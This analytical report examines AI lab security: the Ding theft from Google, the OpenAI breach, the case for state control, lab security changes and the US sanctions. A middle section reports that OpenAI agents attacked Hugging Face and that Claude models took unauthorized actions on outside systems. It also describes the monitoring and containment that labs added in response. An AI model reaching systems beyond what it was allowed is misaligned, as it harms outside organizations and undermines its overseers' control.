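If an employee and an apparent lone hacker could obtain secrets, an intelligence service presumably could have too. This inference is sound as long as the service would have used the same route into the same system.

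The argument is weaker when advocates apply it to a company's security as a whole. Ding's success shows that Google had little in place to stop a trusted employee from taking its secrets, but it is less useful for judging how well Google keeps outsiders out. A state could exploit the same weakness by recruiting an employee, which takes different skills from hacking a server.

Harris and Harris give a more worrying account, from a former OpenAI researcher, of how an attacker might reach the weights. He described one security flaw that could give a user access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights from its servers unnoticed. Together, the flaws would have let someone reach the weights and take them. He said OpenAI's managers and security team knew about both flaws but left them unaddressed for months, and he did not know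 whether anyone had since fixed them.

If the researcher was right, this is stronger evidence about weight security than the forum breach, because it concerns the weights directly. It is also much harder to check, because the account comes from one anonymous former employee and parts of it are redacted. Even if the flaws existed, that would not prove that anyone used them. Harris and Harris infer that adversaries such as China were "likely aware" of the flaws, since even they had heard about them. That is possible, but they heard from a former OpenAI employee who chose to talk to them, and adversaries may not have had such a source.

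All this evidence also goes out of date. Harris and Harris acknowledge that most frontier labs had somewhat improved their security by 2025, though not enough in their view.

### Are companies unable to protect themselves, or unwilling?

Advocates often conflate the claim that AI companies are unable to protect themselves with the claim that they are unwilling to. A company is unable if it lacks something that only a government has, such as classified intelligence about foreign hackers or the legal power to investigate employees thoroughly. It is unwilling if it could buy better protection but would rather spend the money and time on building models. The state has to supply what an unable company lacks, but it could set a security standard for unwilling companies and leave them to meet it.

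Advocates rely mainly on expert judgment to argue that labs cannot protect themselves against states. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security specialist who thought that China, if it made the theft its top priority, could probably steal AGI weights even after a crash security program by the labs. The specialist thought only something like a government project could bring China's chance of success below 10 percent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND for the similar point that companies may be unable to stop determined states without government help.

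Advocates also cite one another. Aschenbrenner refers readers to RAND for details on how to protect against states. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Aschenbrenner and RAND for its claim that labs are far from "state-proof." Harris and Harris mention both Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's recommendation as signs of growing support for a national project. Much of the apparent agreement therefore goes back to one RAND study and a number of unnamed insiders. They may well be right, but the five texts share sources and so do not confirm one another independently.

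The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, calls labs' unwillingness to secure themselves a market failure, because a lab that pays for protection against top Chinese hackers risks falling behind its competitors. It proposes that the government create "Special Compute Zones" for building secure AI infrastructure.

Aschenbrenner gives a rough example in which security measures slow each lab by 10 percent. A lab that adopts them alone falls behind its American rivals, so it has reason not to. If every lab adopts them, none falls behind the others, and the country keeps its lead while advancing at 90 percent of its previous speed. The alternative, in his view, is to advance at full speed and have everything stolen. The case for the measures is weaker if thieves would get only some of the secrets, or if the measures slow research by much more than 10 percent.

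A former OpenAI researcher put it more bluntly to Harris and Harris. He said he had no direct knowledge of what the company's leaders thought, but he guessed they knew China had probably penetrated the company and expected only a minor penalty for bad security, whereas if they fell behind they would lose their chance to build AGI.

The Google case does not fit either explanation well. Google could have found Ding's earlier uploads without government help, and nothing at the trial suggested that it had skipped the search to keep up with a competitor. The failure seems to have been a simple mistake. A legal standard might make such mistakes less likely, but government agencies also make them.

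Aschenbrenner's own examples support leaving security to companies more than he may have intended. He describes trading firms that keep their secrets even though their staff could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He also describes how the physicist Leo Szilard, without a government order, persuaded his colleague Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish a measurement on graphite, after which German scientists relied on a wrong result and chose a worse reactor design.

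Aschenbrenner admits that the government's own record is imperfect, and his list of successful hacks includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. But he argues that nobody else has the necessary powers and expertise. That is fair, but it supports cooperation with the government rather than moving the secrets into government hands.

The speaker in *Security* co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are trying to give American labs the option of reaching SL5, RAND's top security level, within three years. If they succeed, the government might need to do less than Aschenbrenner expected, though companies could still decline to use what the group develops.

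### Does it follow that the state should take over?

The argument so far doesn't establish what the government should do. The state could share intelligence, pay for security equipment, write a binding standard, or run the research itself. These options differ greatly in how much control they take from the companies, and a case that justifies sharing intelligence may not justify government-run research.

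Hendrycks and colleagues agree that AI is vital to national security and that spying on most labs would be easy, perhaps requiring only an unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone. But they consider protection against a superpower "implausible." They argue that it could take years and would drive away the foreign researchers American labs depend on. They would settle for keeping secrets from terrorists and from employees who want to release them on principle.

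Their strategy even relies on some espionage. They expect rival states to watch one another's AI projects and sabotage any that threatens to give one country permanent dominance. They think fear of sabotage would keep each side from seeking such dominance. A perfectly secret American project would upset that balance. They also reject a Manhattan Project for AI because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not wait for it to succeed.

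*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the security of an American superintelligence project as a dilemma. If China can spy on the project, it may keep pace, and if it can't, it may attack the project for fear of what the United States will do with the result. Gathering the work in one guarded place would also give an attacker a single target. The dilemma applies most to a project that openly seeks dominance and less to modest measures such as better background checks, which would be unlikely to provoke a war.

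Harris and Harris see another danger in their own proposal, because the secrecy that protects a superintelligence project from spies would leave a very small group in control of it. They want outside checks in place before the project needs them, protection for whistleblowers, and direct contact between overseers and researchers.

Harris and Harris disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how much secrecy is possible, but both groups propose that the government tell labs more about the threats they face. Supporting this proposal doesn't require taking a view on whether China has already stolen anything or deciding who should own the labs. It probably needs less support from the cases than any other proposal.

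The debate has tended to shift from company property toward national rivalry. In 2025 a House Judiciary subcommittee gave *Protecting Our Edge* the subtitle "Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race." Trade-secret law protects the owner's commercial advantage whoever the thief is, but an arms race concerns the balance between states, which a theft by another American company would barely change.

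### What does the lack of public proof tell us?

Advocates say, as RAND's experts do, that successful state thefts stay hidden. This is their answer to the objection that no court has found a state responsible for stealing AI secrets.

Harris and Harris cite unnamed sources for some of the missing evidence. Lab insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former senior intelligence official said that China had acquired unpublished Google research in cases that remain secret, and that students at Chinese universities could then read it. Outsiders cannot examine these claims, but they still have some value as evidence.

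Invented figures can illustrate how much the silence should change someone's mind. A reader who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a foreign state has stolen important secrets from a frontier lab can imagine 200 equally likely histories, 100 with a theft and 100 without.

- If such thefts become public one time in ten, 10 of the 100 thefts surface and 90 stay hidden. A reader who sees no proof could be in any of those 90 histories or in the 100 without a theft. The probability of theft is therefore 90 in 190, or about 47 percent.
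- If such thefts become public six times in ten, only 40 stay hidden. The probability is then 40 in 140, or about 29 percent.

More generally, if *p* is the initial probability of theft and *s* is the chance that a theft would surface, the probability after no proof surfaces is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). The advocates are right that a lack of proof means little when *s* is small. But it still lowers the probability at least slightly unless *s* is zero, so it is never a reason to believe that a theft has happened.

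The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. If six thefts in ten would surface, someone who begins at 90 percent, perhaps because of experience in counterintelligence, ends at about 78 percent, while someone who begins at 20 percent ends at about 9 percent. Two reasonable people can see the same lack of proof and still disagree widely because they have different views of how states behave in general.

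The absence of public reports should count more against a claim of repeated theft than against a claim of one theft. If a state had carried out ten thefts, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of surfacing, the chance that all ten would stay hidden would be about 35 percent. A reader who began with even odds between ten thefts and none would then put the probability of ten at about 26 percent. The thefts may not be independent, since one agency's secrecy could hide them all, but "regularly stolen" is still harder to reconcile with the absence of reports than "stolen once."

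Anonymous testimony, by contrast, raises the probability that a theft has occurred. If reports like those in *America's Superintelligence Project* are three times as likely to appear when a theft has occurred as when it has not, they raise the probability from 47 percent to about 73 percent. They raise it hardly at all if rumors of Chinese spying would circulate in Silicon Valley anyway. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen as saying that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code, but the quote adds no evidence because Andreessen called this his own assumption.

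The evidence from distillation is more indirect, but it counts against the idea that China already has everything. Harris and Harris think readers should assume that Beijing knows every American lab's algorithmic secrets and has passed them to China's leading AI companies. They list Alibaba as a likely recipient and DeepSeek as a probable one. Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, and operators linked to Alibaba, of distilling Claude. A company with full access to Anthropic's methods and weights would have much less need to do that. This doesn't rule out theft, because the state might have kept what it stole, or the companies might have received methods but no weights.

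Some predictions of hidden theft may never be clearly confirmed or refuted. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but nobody has shown publicly whether he was right. Harris and Harris want the government to declassify threat information quickly so that labs can defend themselves. If officials also published even a rough count of confirmed state thefts from AI companies, outsiders could start using it instead of the invented numbers.

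## What did the labs change, and was it because of these cases?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all tightened their security since 2024. The reasons they gave mostly concern what their own models can do, and none of the three cited the Ding case or the 2023 breach at OpenAI as a reason.

| Date | Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Google | First Frontier Safety Framework | Severe risks from future models |
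| June 2024 | OpenAI | A former NSA director joins the board | The growing importance of cybersecurity |
| 2024 to mid-2025 | OpenAI | Staff vetting, limits on access to projects, systems offline by default | A wish to lead the industry in security |
| February 2025 | Google | Recommended security levels for its most capable models | The need to stop theft of the most dangerous models |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | More than 100 new controls to protect model weights | A new model that might help people make weapons |
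| April 2026 | Anthropic | About 150 product engineers move to security, reliability and privacy | A model that well-resourced attackers might want, and wider use of AI agents |
| April 2026 | Google | A new security level that covers insiders | Insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses in training, stronger isolation and monitoring | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and a model with dangerous hacking skills |
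| August 2026 | Anthropic | Pauses in testing and training, real-time monitoring | Its own models' break-ins at other organizations |

A company's silence about a theft is weak evidence that the theft had no effect. Google had a particular reason to keep quiet, because Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets since Google had failed to take reasonable measures to protect them, as Bloomberg Government reported. Announcing fixes for the weaknesses Ding exploited might have helped his defense. The timing of a security change and whether it addressed the weaknesses the theft exposed therefore matter more here than whether the company cited the case.

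### OpenAI's new rules fit the breach better than they fit DeepSeek

Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024. OpenAI put him on the board's Safety and Security Committee and stressed the need to protect its training computers, model weights and customer data (OpenAI, 2024). The public did not learn of the 2023 breach until three weeks later, so public pressure over it cannot explain the appointment. OpenAI had told its board about the breach in 2023, but most of those directors had since left.

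Other explanations are plausible. The Decoder noted that critics had been attacking OpenAI over safety for weeks, after the breakup of its superalignment team, and that the company was working with the US military on cybersecurity. A former NSA director could reassure both the critics and the military. OpenAI did not mention the military work in its announcement, so the evidence that government business was a cause is circumstantial.

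The changes reported in July 2025 were more concrete. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* summarizes a Financial Times report that cited people close to OpenAI. They said the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) explains that OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek was distillation.

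OpenAI vetted staff more closely, introduced biometric entry checks and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. It also limited employees to projects they were cleared for, a practice called "information tenting." According to The Decoder, staff working on the o1 model, code-named Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, so this restriction must have begun before DeepSeek's January 2025 release.

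These measures would do very little against distillation, which requires no access to the building or internal documents. They would do much more against a breach like that of the staff forum in 2023, because with tenting, someone who broke into one employee's account would see only that employee's projects.

The timing of OpenAI's changes therefore suggests a response to DeepSeek, although the measures themselves better fit the breach. Both may have contributed, since a strong Chinese competitor would make executives worry more about weaknesses they already knew about. But City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that a company spokesperson denied OpenAI was responding to any specific breach. The denial is some evidence against the breach as a cause, though a company has little to gain from reminding investors of a past breach.

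The new rules were also limited because biometric checks keep out strangers but not employees. Prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room in September 2026.

### Anthropic's 2025 standard left out the most capable spies

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards, so the company added security measures against theft as well as restrictions on what Claude would answer.

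Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that the security standard should stop, including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and state-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted methods. The standard is not meant to stop state programs that specifically target Anthropic, whether by new hacking techniques or by recruiting an employee, nor about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

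Anthropic left these attackers out because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. That reasoning makes sense for weapons, since a state with its own weapons laboratories has less need of a chatbot's help, but much less sense for a contest over AI itself, because a state with data centers and engineers would gain the most from stolen weights. ASL-3 was therefore designed for a different danger from the one Aschenbrenner and other advocates described.

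The standard also covers only some insiders. Anthropic promised strong controls against "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that handle the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have or can request such access and are the employees best placed to steal the weights, but said it was still working on protections against them.

One control does make theft harder for these employees. Anyone who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic wrote about this control in July 2023, five months before Google learned what Ding had done, so the idea cannot have come from his case.

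Another control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. It would not have stopped Ding, because he worked from his laptop, which the limit does not cover. Documents are also small enough to copy quickly under such a limit. In a hypothetical example with a limit of 10 megabytes per second, a thief would need more than two days to copy two terabytes of weights, which gives the security team time to notice, but only about eight minutes to copy a 5-gigabyte folder of documents.

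Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on company devices. The Wire China reported that Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop, which that rule might have blocked. But he copied the secrets with Apple's notes app and uploaded them to an online account, and many companies let their staff use both kinds of software.

Anthropic began a much larger effort in early April 2026. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

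Anthropic began seconding the engineers in April, three months before it reported that its models had broken into other organizations' systems (Fortune, 2026). The order is easy to get wrong because Anthropic first described this effort on August 31, after the break-ins. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* makes the move sound new by writing that the company "is seconding" the engineers.

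Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its exposure had been growing faster than its defenses. It considered its new model, Mythos, capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle. Fear of future theft was therefore one of the stated reasons for the April effort, but Anthropic named no past case.

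### Did Google learn from Ding?

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on May 17, 2024, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. A wider trend among AI companies explains the date better than Ding's indictment about ten weeks earlier. Companies had been publishing policies of this kind, which include security measures, since September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

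Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels the following February, with better protection for the weights of models that have more dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind made the change that looks most like a response to Ding's case on April 17, 2026, eleven weeks after a jury convicted him. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced "Security Level 2+," which supplements RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, round-the-clock incident response and simulated attacks modeled on leading hacking groups.

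The trial had just exposed Google's failure to stop an insider, and two months before the update prosecutors had charged two more former Google engineers. These cases probably had some influence on the new level. But its stated justification is the danger of the models, not any theft, and RAND had already identified insiders as one of the biggest risks for a lab at SL2.

These levels fit the Ding case poorly because Google recommends them for protecting model weights, whereas Ding took documents about chips and data centers. Google already had insider-threat investigators in 2023, and the one who questioned Ding took his word. Requiring investigators to check a suspect's earlier uploads would address that mistake more directly than another background check. So would limiting who can read the documents, if the defense was right that more than 160,000 people could open many of them.

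Google spokesperson José Castañeda came closer to linking better security to a theft, but in a separate case, that of the engineers accused of taking files to Iran. "We have enhanced safeguards to protect our confidential information," he said, according to Fox Business' *Silicon Valley engineers charged with stealing Google trade secrets*. He could have meant that Google had strengthened its safeguards since the theft, or just that they were strong. Google's statement after Ding's conviction, as quoted by The Wire China, thanked the jury for sending a clear message that stealing trade secrets has serious consequences, but didn't mention any changes at Google.

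### When the models were the intruders

OpenAI made one security change in the summer of 2026 for reasons unrelated to spying. After its own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It let work resume one project at a time, once each project was safe.

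OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. In this stage of training, a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

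OpenAI strengthened the barriers around programs that run code written by a model, so that breaking one would not be enough to reach the internet. It also began checking its models' internal activity for signs of trouble as they generate text. Its security staff aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the alert is among the most serious, they are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work.

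On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside company was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, so the models did not need to break out. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos had also taken unauthorized actions on the internet, during a test that deliberately gave it access.

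Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own hacking tests, and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it used the training pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments. Anthropic admitted that its April effort had missed the hacking tests, especially those run by other companies. The 150 engineers in that effort were therefore not responding to the July disclosures, and their work did not protect against the problems disclosed.

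OpenAI made its changes after the Hugging Face attack, named the attack as a cause, and added barriers that address the way the agents got out, so the attack meets all three tests of influence. This link is far stronger than any between an espionage case and a change at a lab. The response also cost more, and neither the Ding case nor the 2023 breach is known to have made a lab pause training.

Part of the contrast comes from what outsiders could see. OpenAI kept the 2023 incident to itself, but it had little chance of doing so this time because the agents attacked another company. A lab may react just as strongly to a theft the public never learns about, without explaining why.

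### Which controls work in both directions?

A thief may need a connection from the lab's computers to the internet to copy weights, and a model may need one to reach the outside world. Blocking outgoing traffic by default obstructs both. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, which leaves fewer useful passwords for a hacker or a model to find.

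The two problems overlap much less when an authorized employee takes documents. The table gives a rough judgment of how well the labs' controls address each problem.

| Control | Outsider stealing weights | Employee copying documents, like Ding | Model getting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outgoing traffic from research computers | Strong | Weak, because the files are on a laptop | Strong |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Strong | Useful only if it covers the documents | Useful |
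| Limits on how fast data can leave | Strong | Weak, because documents are small | Stops a model copying its own weights, but not attacking others |
| Limiting staff to their own projects | Useful | Useful, though an employee can still copy documents from those projects | Useful if the model works through an employee's account |
| Staff vetting and biometric entry | Useful against impostors | Weak against a trusted employee | None |
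| Real-time monitoring of models | Useful if the thief uses the lab's own models | None | Strong |

Anthropic says its security must now address the theft of weights and the escape of its own models together. It adds that someone could turn its models, or another company's, against Anthropic's systems. Google DeepMind likewise writes that protecting weights from thieves also guards against a model copying itself out of the company. A lab that tightens security because it fears its own models will therefore also make its weights harder to steal, but it will not necessarily get better at catching an employee like Ding.

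### What the labs claim, and who has checked

None of the three companies claims in these documents that it could stop a leading intelligence service determined to steal its weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 aims to make the company "highly protected" against most attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3 except for the insiders ASL-3 leaves out. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it applies its strictest safeguards to Astra and to other hacking-related work, but did not say which RAND level they correspond to.

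Google uses RAND's scale most directly, but it gives recommended levels, which are not a report on what it has achieved. It recommends these levels for five kinds of model:

- Level 2+ for a model that could substantially help people carry out attacks with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, or that could manipulate people on a large scale.
- Level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research.
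- Level 4 for a model that could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost, provided that the whole industry adopts that level.

Google says its security levels follow RAND's goals, not the specific measures RAND lists. It also allows itself to develop or release a model without the recommended protection if it judges its security adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. This exception makes commercial sense, but a lab can then use another lab's weak security to justify its own.

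Google also acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it considers security above level 2+ probably not worth the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could use AI too. It wrote this in April, three months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes theft of such a model look more dangerous, though it does not disprove the argument about defenders.

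Outsiders have checked some of this work. In 2025 Anthropic held four security certifications that involved audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors also reviewed its initial design for ASL-3 and suggested improvements, and the company hires specialists to attack its systems. The certifications show that a company follows sensible procedures, which is useful against ordinary attackers, but they do not measure whether an intelligence service could get through. Google says it tests its security infrastructure with simulated attacks, but does not say in the framework whether outsiders run them.

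METR has published an independent review of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic plans to work with METR on a review of its own incidents. These reviews can show what the models did and why the barriers failed, but they are not designed to determine whether an employee could steal the company's research or whether a foreign state already has it.

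## What did governments do, and did they cite the cases?

The US government cited the Ding case when it announced his indictment and conviction, and again when it sanctioned five Chinese companies. All of these actions punish people or companies after a theft. The policies meant to make labs harder to steal from mostly mention theft in general terms, and some date from before either case became public.

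### How officials presented Ding

Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the indictment on March 6, 2024, at a lawyers' conference in San Francisco. He said the Justice Department would not tolerate theft of AI technology that could put national security at risk. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said the charges illustrated how far affiliates of Chinese companies would go to steal American innovation. Both men presented the theft as a national problem, but Wray blamed companies, not the Chinese government. That matched the charges, which at the time were only for theft of trade secrets.

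The department credited the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which it runs with the Commerce Department to keep advanced technology away from hostile states. The two departments created the strike force in February 2023, ten months before Google noticed any of Ding's uploads, so his case cannot have been the reason for it. The case gave the strike force a prominent success. By crediting it, officials also presented a theft by a departing employee as part of a campaign against foreign governments almost a year before prosecutors charged him with helping one.

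The FBI described the January 2026 verdict against Ding as the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Less than seven months later, Judge Chhabria acquitted him on those counts. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to the Associated Press, so a higher court could still reinstate the convictions.

Members of Congress wrote letters in response to the 2023 breach at OpenAI, but there have been no known charges or sanctions. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker.

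### A sanctions law that needs no foreign government

On October 19, 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, on the start-up program MiraclePlus and on three MiraclePlus affiliates. It used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on January 5, 2023. Cleary Trade Watch's *PAIP Act Authorizes Sanctions for Trade Secret Theft by Chinese Actors* (2023) quotes Senator Ben Sasse, one of the law's backers, who wanted to use economic tools to "slam the door on the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] and other adversaries." But the law applies to thieves from any foreign country, whether or not they have ties to a government.

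Under the text in the U.S. Code, the president must report to Congress at least once a year on foreign people and organizations involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The report has to name:

- anyone who knowingly took part in such a theft or benefited from it;
- anyone who gave it significant financial, material or technological support;
- organizations that these people or companies own or control, or that act for them;
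- the chief executives and directors of the foreign companies involved.

The theft must have occurred on or after January 5, 2023. It must also have contributed to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or be reasonably likely to cause one. People count as acting "knowingly" if they should have known what was going on, even if they did not.

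Once the report names an organization, the president must choose at least five penalties from a menu of twelve, unless he decides that a waiver is in the national interest. The penalties for the three MiraclePlus affiliates appear in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury office that administers sanctions. There are exactly five:

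- a freeze on property within US reach and a ban on nearly all transactions;
- a limit of $10 million a year on loans from American financial institutions;
- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of the organization's shares or debt.

OFAC's entries for the affiliates freeze their property, but some coverage makes the penalties sound milder. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), which reproduces an article by VOA's Chinese service, describes sanctions on this list as "non-blocking," meaning that they do not freeze property.

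The State Department had used the law only once before, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools called Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero publicly advertises that its customers include the Russian government, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, had pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker eight components of hacking tools that his employer meant only for the US government and selected allies. He received 87 months in prison, about seven times Ding's sentence.

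The State Department chose the same five penalties for Operation Zero that OFAC lists for the MiraclePlus affiliates, but it had much stronger evidence in the Russian case. Williams admitted selling the secrets, and the Treasury identified Operation Zero as the buyer. At Ding's trial, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone in China.

### Which theft do the sanctions punish?

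The law's starting date excludes more than half of the documents that the government said contained trade secrets. Ding had uploaded 55 of the 105 by the end of July 2022. At most 50 fall within the period the law covers, and fewer if he uploaded any between August 2022 and early January 2023. The charges run until April 17, 2023, so at least some of the theft probably happened after the law took effect. Several reports on the sanctions repeat the figure of more than 2,000 pages, but that figure includes everything from May 2022 onward.

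The government would not have this problem if it could count Ding's download of the secrets to his own computer in December 2023 as a theft. In the criminal case, Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same documents twice. The State Department was applying a different law, so his view does not settle the matter. The sanctions law borrows its definition of a trade secret from the criminal code but does not define theft. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code counts unauthorized downloading as economic or industrial espionage, but that definition applies only to that section.

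The State Department accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, according to the Associated Press. Ding incorporated the company in October 2023, six months after the period covered by the charges ended, so the company cannot have taken part in the uploads. It could have benefited from them, and since Ding ran the company, it would be hard to argue that nobody there knew about the theft.

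The benefit is less clear. Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But Chhabria found that Ding had never built a product from the documents. The State Department stressed that Ding had touted his experience with Google and claimed that his company could replicate Google's infrastructure. Most plausibly, then, the files, or Ding's familiarity with them, helped him impress investors.

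Ding himself is not on the list. The law covers only foreign persons and treats anyone in the United States as an American, so the government could not have sanctioned him while he was in the country.

Rongshu, the first Chinese start-up to hire Ding, is a more surprising omission. On the public facts, it was more closely connected to the theft than any company on the list except Zhisuan. Its chairman is the only person in China known to have asked Ding about Google's internal documents. He asked in August 2022, before the law's starting date, but Ding was still working for Rongshu when he made the uploads in early 2023. By contrast, Ding applied to MiraclePlus only at the end of May, after the last of those uploads. The State Department may have had evidence about MiraclePlus that did not come out at the trial, or it may have found too little evidence that Rongshu benefited.

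### Did MiraclePlus invest?

MiraclePlus matters far more to Chinese technology than Zhisuan does. Sam Altman, then president of the American start-up program Y Combinator, recruited Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, who joined in 2018 to help create its Chinese branch. When Y Combinator withdrew from China a year later, Lu and his team continued as MiraclePlus. The Straits Times reports that they have since backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, both of which are considering stock-market listings in Hong Kong.

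The State Department said MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for equity. MiraclePlus denied investing and said it had received no warning of the sanctions. It is trying to have them lifted through what it called "candid communication."

The trial evidence supports part of the State Department's account. MiraclePlus admitted Ding to its program, which normally buys a stake in each start-up it accepts. Ding also presented Zhisuan at a MiraclePlus conference, according to a court order cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

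None of this proves that MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan. A start-up can win a place in a program and never complete the investment deal, and Zhisuan had little time to complete one before the FBI seized Ding's devices, about three months after he incorporated the company. A bank record or Zhisuan's register of shareholders could show whether MiraclePlus invested. If it did not, the government's stated reason for listing it is wrong, although MiraclePlus might still have helped Zhisuan in other ways.

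Even a completed investment would not clearly fit the law. The State Department treated the seed capital as significant support connected to the theft, according to EconoTimes. But Ding finished the uploads before MiraclePlus had even accepted him, so its money could not have helped him make them. The espionage charges failed in court because of the same gap between the theft and the later business. The government could answer that the law also covers some goods and services provided to benefit from a theft, or that the theft continued until the download in December.

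The law requires that those who took part in the theft or benefited from it did so "knowingly", but it sets no such requirement for those who gave support. An investor who honestly believed Ding was selling his own expertise could therefore face the same penalties as one who knew about the files.

The sanctions will probably hurt MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, whose founder has been sentenced to prison. A venture firm has investors, bank accounts and stakes in other companies, and the freeze could disrupt all of them. OFAC gave Americans until January 19, 2027, to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus and its affiliates, but EconoTimes notes that this grace period does not cover Zhisuan.

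### Did the government get around the acquittal?

A judge found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. Two months later, the executive branch used a national-security law to sanction his company, which appears to have given officials a result they had failed to get in court.

In strictly legal terms, the sanctions do not conflict with the court's ruling, because the two laws have different requirements. Economic espionage requires intent or knowledge that a theft will benefit a foreign government. The sanctions law requires a significant theft and a significant threat, whoever benefits. The State Department also seems to have relied on the part of the verdict that survived. *США ввели санкции против пяти структур, связанных с гражданином Китая* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, summarizes the department's statement as citing the seven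 theft convictions and saying that Ding had stolen for himself and for technology companies based in China. Chhabria upheld those convictions for a similar reason.

The government's case is weaker on whether the theft endangered the country. Prosecutors did not have to prove this at trial, so the convictions do not show it. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that the "significant threat" standard gives the government substantial discretion. Under this law, the president makes the finding himself, without having to prove it to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

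It is hard to see a significant threat in the public evidence about the theft. Chhabria called it "feeble," and the FBI seized Ding's devices almost three years before the sanctions. A threat could remain if someone has another copy, or if Ding passed on what he had learned. The government may have classified evidence of either, since the law lets the president add a classified annex to his report. Without such evidence, the best argument for the sanctions is deterrence. Foreign investors may ask harder questions about where a founder's technology came from if they could lose access to dollars for not asking.

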